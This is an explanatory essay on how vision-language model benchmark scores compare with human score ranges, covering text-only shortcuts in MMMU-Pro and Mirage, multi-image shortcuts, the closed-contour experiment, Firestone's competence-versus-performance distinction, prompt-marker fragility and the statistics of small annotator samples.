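The obvious shortcut on a visual benchmark is to answer from the text alone. One question in *MMMU* asks for the stages of a viral infection shown in a diagram. A language model given only the text wrote that it couldn't see the diagram, listed the stages in their standard order, and was marked correct.

*MMMU-Pro* filtered out *MMMU* questions that language models could answer without the images. Four models each tried every question ten times from the text alone. A model counted as able to answer a question if it was right more than five times, and the researchers removed every question that at least three of the four could answer. They sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, and experts then discarded 70 with a weak connection to their images.

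The table shows how accuracy (in percent) changed at each step for four of the 22 models tested. The last column is for the screenshot version.

| | *MMMU* | Filtered | Filtered, ten options | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3 | 63.7 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8 | 52.3 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9 | 46.8 | 35.9 | 14.1 |
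| Random choice | 22.1 | 24.9 | 12.8 | 12.4 |

The filtering step is the most relevant here, because adding answer options also reduces lucky guesses. Filtering lowered the 22 models' scores by between 1.6 and 9.2 points. The three human scores fell by less than one point when the researchers recalculated them on the filtered questions that the students had answered. So the removed questions were easier than average for models but only slightly so for people, as we would expect if models had been getting some of them right from the text.

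The drop doesn't measure exactly how much the models relied on this shortcut. A model might use the diagram of the virus even if it could also give the order of the stages without it. The filter would then remove a question that the model answered properly. The filtered benchmark also includes many questions from outside the set used for the original scores.

Newer models can answer many of the remaining questions without images too. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from all 1,730 questions without telling the models. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro still answered between 45% and 50% of these four-option questions correctly. The researchers suggest several causes, including patterns in how people write questions and answers, and test questions that leaked into the training data.

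When researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on this benchmark and two others. Filters based on asking models to guess may therefore miss some questions that models can answer without the image.

Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 428. With the images, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% on these, Gemini 2.5 Pro 68.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 72.8%. All three models had got these questions wrong without the images, so scores this high show that the images helped. The researchers say they don't claim that models never use images. But nobody can place these scores within a human range without a human score on the same 428 questions.

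A small language model trained on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed, outperformed the leading vision-language models on a held-out test set and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It can't have any ability to read X-rays, because it never receives one. Its training on more than half a million questions from the same benchmark presumably taught it which answers tend to be right.

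### Questions that need only one of several pictures

Removing all the images doesn't reveal every visual shortcut. Some benchmarks include questions about several images, to test whether a model can combine information from them. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 32,688 such questions from 19 benchmarks and found that a single image or the text alone was enough to answer 24.2% of them.

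To find out whether models take advantage of this, they replaced some of the images with plain grey and calculated

*ρ* = (*A*one − *A*text)/(*A*all − *A*text),

where *A*text is a model's accuracy with every image hidden, *A*one its accuracy with one image visible, and *A*all its accuracy with all of them visible. If a model scores 30% from the text, 40% with one image and 80% with all of them, *ρ* is 0.2, so one image provides a fifth of the benefit.

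Across 23 models, the median *ρ* was 0.78 on the questions the researchers had removed because one image or the text alone was enough to answer them, and 0.18 on the questions they kept.

But models also seem to take the shortcut of answering from one image when a question requires several. On such questions, 75% to 85% of three models' wrong answers matched an answer that the same model gave when it could see only one image. Random wrong answers would have matched about half of the time. A better benchmark doesn't stop models from taking shortcuts, but it lowers their scores when they do.

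### Closed and open shapes

Shortcuts can be hard to spot in advance. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke and colleagues designed a task that seemed to require looking at a whole shape. Each image contained an outline made of three to nine straight lines, surrounded by shorter distracting figures. The outline was closed in half of the images and had a gap in the rest. The researchers expected neural networks to struggle, because people are thought to solve such tasks by following the line all the way around.

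People scored 88.4%, and ResNet-50, a network the researchers had trained on similar images, scored 99.95%. The true difference is probably larger, because people compared two images and chose the one with the closed shape, which is easier than judging one image at a time.

These scores alone do not show that the network had learned what a closed shape is, so the researchers tested it on 15 altered versions of the images without further training. It still did well when the outlines were curved or had more sides, and when there were no distracting figures. But its accuracy fell to about chance when they changed the colour or thickness of the lines. People scored 90.5% when the lines were white instead of black.

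The researchers also trained a second network, BagNet-33, which could only use patches of 33 by 33 pixels and so could not follow an outline across the image. It still reached nearly 90%. The researchers had unintentionally left a clue in the images. All the lines in the distracting figures were fairly long, so a short line with a loose end had to belong to an open outline.

ResNet-50 probably used a different method from BagNet-33, because it did well on some altered images that BagNet-33 failed. We know that the task didn't require following the whole outline, but we don't know how ResNet-50 solved it. Its failures with coloured lines don't prove that it had no grasp of closed shapes, because it had trained only on black lines and the new colours might have disrupted an earlier stage of its processing.

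### Why success still counts

Defenders of the argument can reply that we judge people the same way. A teacher can't inspect a pupil's concepts, so she asks a range of questions, changes the numbers and wording, and concludes that the pupil understands if the answers stay correct. If a model passes equally varied tests, it seems arbitrary to demand more from it.

Matching people on a benchmark is stronger evidence that a model has an ability when a model without it would be unlikely to match them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model with the ability has a 90% chance of matching people, while a model that uses shortcuts has a 60% chance. A match then multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which would raise a 50% estimate to 60%. If researchers alter the items so that the chances become 80% and 5%, a match multiplies the odds by 16 and raises the same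 50% estimate to 94%.

Mitchell and Krakauer explain why the same test can be better evidence of understanding in a person than in a model. A pupil can't memorise the statistical patterns in half a million exam questions, so a good result leaves few explanations other than understanding. A large model can learn these patterns, including many that the people who write the test can't see. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that any test might contain enough patterns for a very large model to score almost perfectly without humanlike understanding.

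Taken to its limit, this objection would mean that no test result could count in a model's favour. Each altered version of a test rules out some shortcuts, and a set of shortcuts that works on every version starts to look like the ability itself. Mitchell and Krakauer also ask whether it would still make sense to call the patterns "shortcuts" if they produced abilities equivalent to human understanding.

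### The argument from a low score

Critics of AI sometimes make the opposite argument:

1. Anyone with the ability would score at least as well as the worst annotator.
2. The model scores below the worst annotator.
3. Therefore, the model lacks the ability.

The weak point is the assumption that a system with the ability will get a decent score. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, examines this assumption using the distinction in linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. People who know English well still stumble over long sentences because their memory is limited.

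Babies are a good example of competence that is easy to miss. They may drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. In experiments, babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float without support, as if surprised.

Firestone makes three proposals for fairer comparisons between people and machines:

- **Give machines human limits.** Tiny changes to a photograph can make a network mistake a cat for a dog, although people see no difference. But people view images through imperfect eyes and on imperfect screens. When researchers put a model of the retina in front of several networks, the changes needed to fool them also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
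- **Give people machine limits.** Some networks label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd until one learns that they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
- **Adapt the task to each.** Sometimes a fair test requires different materials, as in the recognition-gap experiments, where people and networks needed different image patches.

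Firestone's third proposal also covers training. When researchers took networks that usually classify by texture and trained them on images in which texture was useless, they began to classify by shape instead. This shows that the networks could learn to use shape, but not that they had a hidden ability to do so before the retraining, so it is weaker evidence of competence than the experiment with babies.

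Language models provide a similar case. Keller and Eisenmann describe a story in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 failed to infer that the person would now know what was inside, and Ullman concluded that such models probably can't track beliefs. Other researchers later found that models made far fewer of these mistakes if the story spelled out what transparency implies, so the errors often came from reasoning about the bag rather than about beliefs.

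The comparison can also be unfair if it sets the human standard too high. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Buckner, 2019) uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. A worst-annotator score gives some protection against this habit, since an actual person achieved it. A composite of different people's best scores encourages it, since the composite can exceed what any one person achieved.

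### A red circle or a square

Small details of a test can change a model's score enough to move it into or out of a human range. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on questions about marked points in images. One task asked which of two points was nearer to the camera, so chance was 50%. The standard marker was a small red circle with a label above it, and they tried 16 other styles that differed in colour, shape, size or label.

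Changing the marker shifted accuracy by up to 21% on the same questions. The table gives three models' scores and ranks on a small depth test.

| | Standard circle | Square | Larger label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.4% (1st) | 90.6% (1st) | 85.9% (1st) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6% (2nd) | 84.7% (2nd) | 76.5% (5th) |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.5% (4th) | 63.5% (8th) | 77.6% (3rd) |

If the worst annotator on this test had scored 70%, InternVL3-8B would have been within the human range with circles and below it with squares. The argument from a low score would then imply that the model could judge depth with circles but not with squares, even though the photographs and points were the same.

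Some of the changes in rank reflect tiny differences in score. The percentages fit a test of 85 questions, so InternVL3-8B leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by one correct answer with the larger label. Its drop from 65 correct answers to 54 with squares is harder to dismiss as chance. On a much larger set of questions, every model had at least one marker style that changed its accuracy by more than chance would explain.

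A defender can use this result to point out that InternVL3-8B can judge depth in most of the photographs, since it does so when the markers are circles. A critic can reply that someone who really perceives depth wouldn't do worse when the markers are squares. The model's ability is probably less robust than a person's, but that doesn't mean it has none. Feng and colleagues didn't test people with the different markers, so we don't know how much human scores would vary. The nine models are also no longer the best available, and newer ones may vary less.

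### When failure does count

Under Firestone's distinction, researchers can still show that a model lacks an ability, because not every failure can be blamed on the test. If a model still fails each time they remove a possible obstacle, its failure becomes better evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Firestone gives the example of a chimpanzee called Nim. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught Nim sign language in a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it much more plausible that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

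Researchers can also test a suspected obstacle separately. Models scored lower on screenshots in *MMMU-Pro*, possibly because they couldn't read the text, so *MMMU-Pro* also tested how accurately they could copy it out. LLaVA-OneVision-72B did this almost as accurately as InternVL2-Llama3-76B, a model of similar size (87.8% and 88.1%), but answered only 24% of the questions correctly, compared with 38%. Poor reading doesn't explain the difference between the two models. Similarly, the open-answer format is unlikely to explain the low scores on hidden words in *GestaltBench*, because the best model did very well on contour pictures in the same format.

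Even a careful negative conclusion may apply only to the systems tested. Firestone's main example of a deep difference was a set of puzzles about whether two shapes are the same. Nine networks had scored at or near chance on them. People solved one of the puzzles after six examples, while the best network still failed it after a million. Firestone concluded that networks of this kind probably lacked the ability.

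Funke and colleagues got a different result with ResNet-50, which was much larger than the earlier networks and had already been trained on ordinary photographs. It reached high accuracy on all the puzzles of this kind after training on 28,000 examples of each. With only 1,000 examples, it still did worse on "same or different" puzzles than on puzzles about position. Firestone, who knew of this result, described the method as inefficient brute force. Funke and colleagues reply that people bring a lifetime of visual experience to the puzzles, so it isn't fair to compare the number of examples each needs.

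It was reasonable to conclude that the nine networks couldn't do the task, but the broader claim that networks without feedback connections can't learn the task was wrong.

Keller and Eisenmann add that abilities come in degrees, and they criticise the assumption that a machine either has an ability at the human level or lacks it entirely. People differ too, and nobody would say that the worst annotator has no spatial ability. A model that scores 65% on two-option questions when the worst annotator scores 70% probably has some of that ability, unless it reached its score through shortcuts.

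### From ability to understanding

Even if a model passes all these tests and we accept that it has the ability, researchers still disagree about whether it understands. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

Many critics argue that language models learn the form of language but not its meaning, because they have no experience of the world. A model can use the word "tickle" without having felt a tickle. Vision-language models weaken this objection a little, since they connect words to pictures, but they still don't feel anything when they see someone being tickled.

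Mitchell and Krakauer took a middle position. They thought the models of 2022 lacked the concepts behind human understanding, but they were open to the idea that machines have a new, nonhuman kind of understanding. They described robust generalisation and reasoning as largely missing. Some of the evidence has since changed, as language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

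Keller and Eisenmann mention that result but say it is still disputed what such performance reveals about a model's cognition. They mainly argue against dismissing machine understanding too early. People often dismiss it on the grounds that language models only learn to predict the next word. Keller and Eisenmann reply that simple goals can produce complicated abilities, just as evolution's pressure to survive and reproduce led to social bonds.

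They also point to evidence from inside models. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they traced an intermediate step in which the model identified Texas before it arrived at Austin. A model-based account requires this kind of evidence, which no accuracy score could provide. But the method succeeds on only some prompts, and it has not fully explained how any large model works.

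Asadi and colleagues are more sceptical about visual understanding. The models they tested often described images that nobody had provided, and these descriptions looked just like descriptions of real images. A convincing explanation from a model is therefore not good evidence that it used the image. They recommend routinely testing models with and without the image and reporting the difference.

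Keller and Eisenmann argue that models might understand. This is compatible with Asadi and colleagues' argument that current benchmarks often can't show whether models understand.

### Where the model falls in the range

A model's position in the human range tells us more when researchers have measured that range well. They might, for example, test 99 people from a clearly described group, who all make an effort and answer the same 500 items under the same conditions as the model. Many papers instead test three people on far fewer items.

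If *n* people take a test and then another person from the same group takes it, the newcomer has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of scoring below all the others and the same chance of scoring above them all, ignoring ties. With 99 people, each chance is 1%. With three people, each chance is 25%, so an ordinary fourth person would fall outside the "human range" set by the first three half the time.

If the human range is well measured, a model that scores below the worst annotator is less accurate on these items than almost anyone in the group. That is a good reason to doubt that the model has the ability, but researchers should first try other formats and instructions. If the range comes from only three people, scoring just below the worst of them means little, because a quarter of ordinary people would also score below that person. A very large gap can still be convincing, since three people who all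 score 90% are unlikely to come from a group that typically scores 40%.

When a model scores between the worst and best annotators, a well-measured range lets researchers estimate what share of people it outperforms, which is more useful than saying that it is "within human range". If the items also have no known shortcuts, the result supports the claim that the model has the ability to a similar degree as people. If only three people were tested, a model inside the range could be anywhere from well below average to well above it. The range may also be wide mainly because of luck, as it probably was for *MMMU*.

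A model that scores above the best of 99 annotators is more accurate on these items than nearly everyone in the group they came from, though specialists from outside that group might still do better. If there were only three annotators, another person from the same group would have a one-in-four chance of beating them all. Neither result is much stronger evidence of understanding than a score within the human range, because a model can also beat people by using shortcuts, as the X-ray model did without being given an X-ray.

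Beating the majority vote of a group of people is usually harder than beating an average person, but how much harder depends on the number of voters. If each person has an 80% chance of answering a two-option item correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, a vote of three is right about 90% of the time and a vote of 11 about 99%. Real votes improve less because people make some of the same mistakes. If a model beats the vote of a large, well-tested group, that is a good reason to trust it over the group's consensus on similar items, but beating a vote of three may only require a score that many individuals could reach.

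A model that beats the vote must have been right on some items that most people got wrong. Researchers can look at those items to find out whether the cause was image size, subject knowledge or a wrong reference answer.
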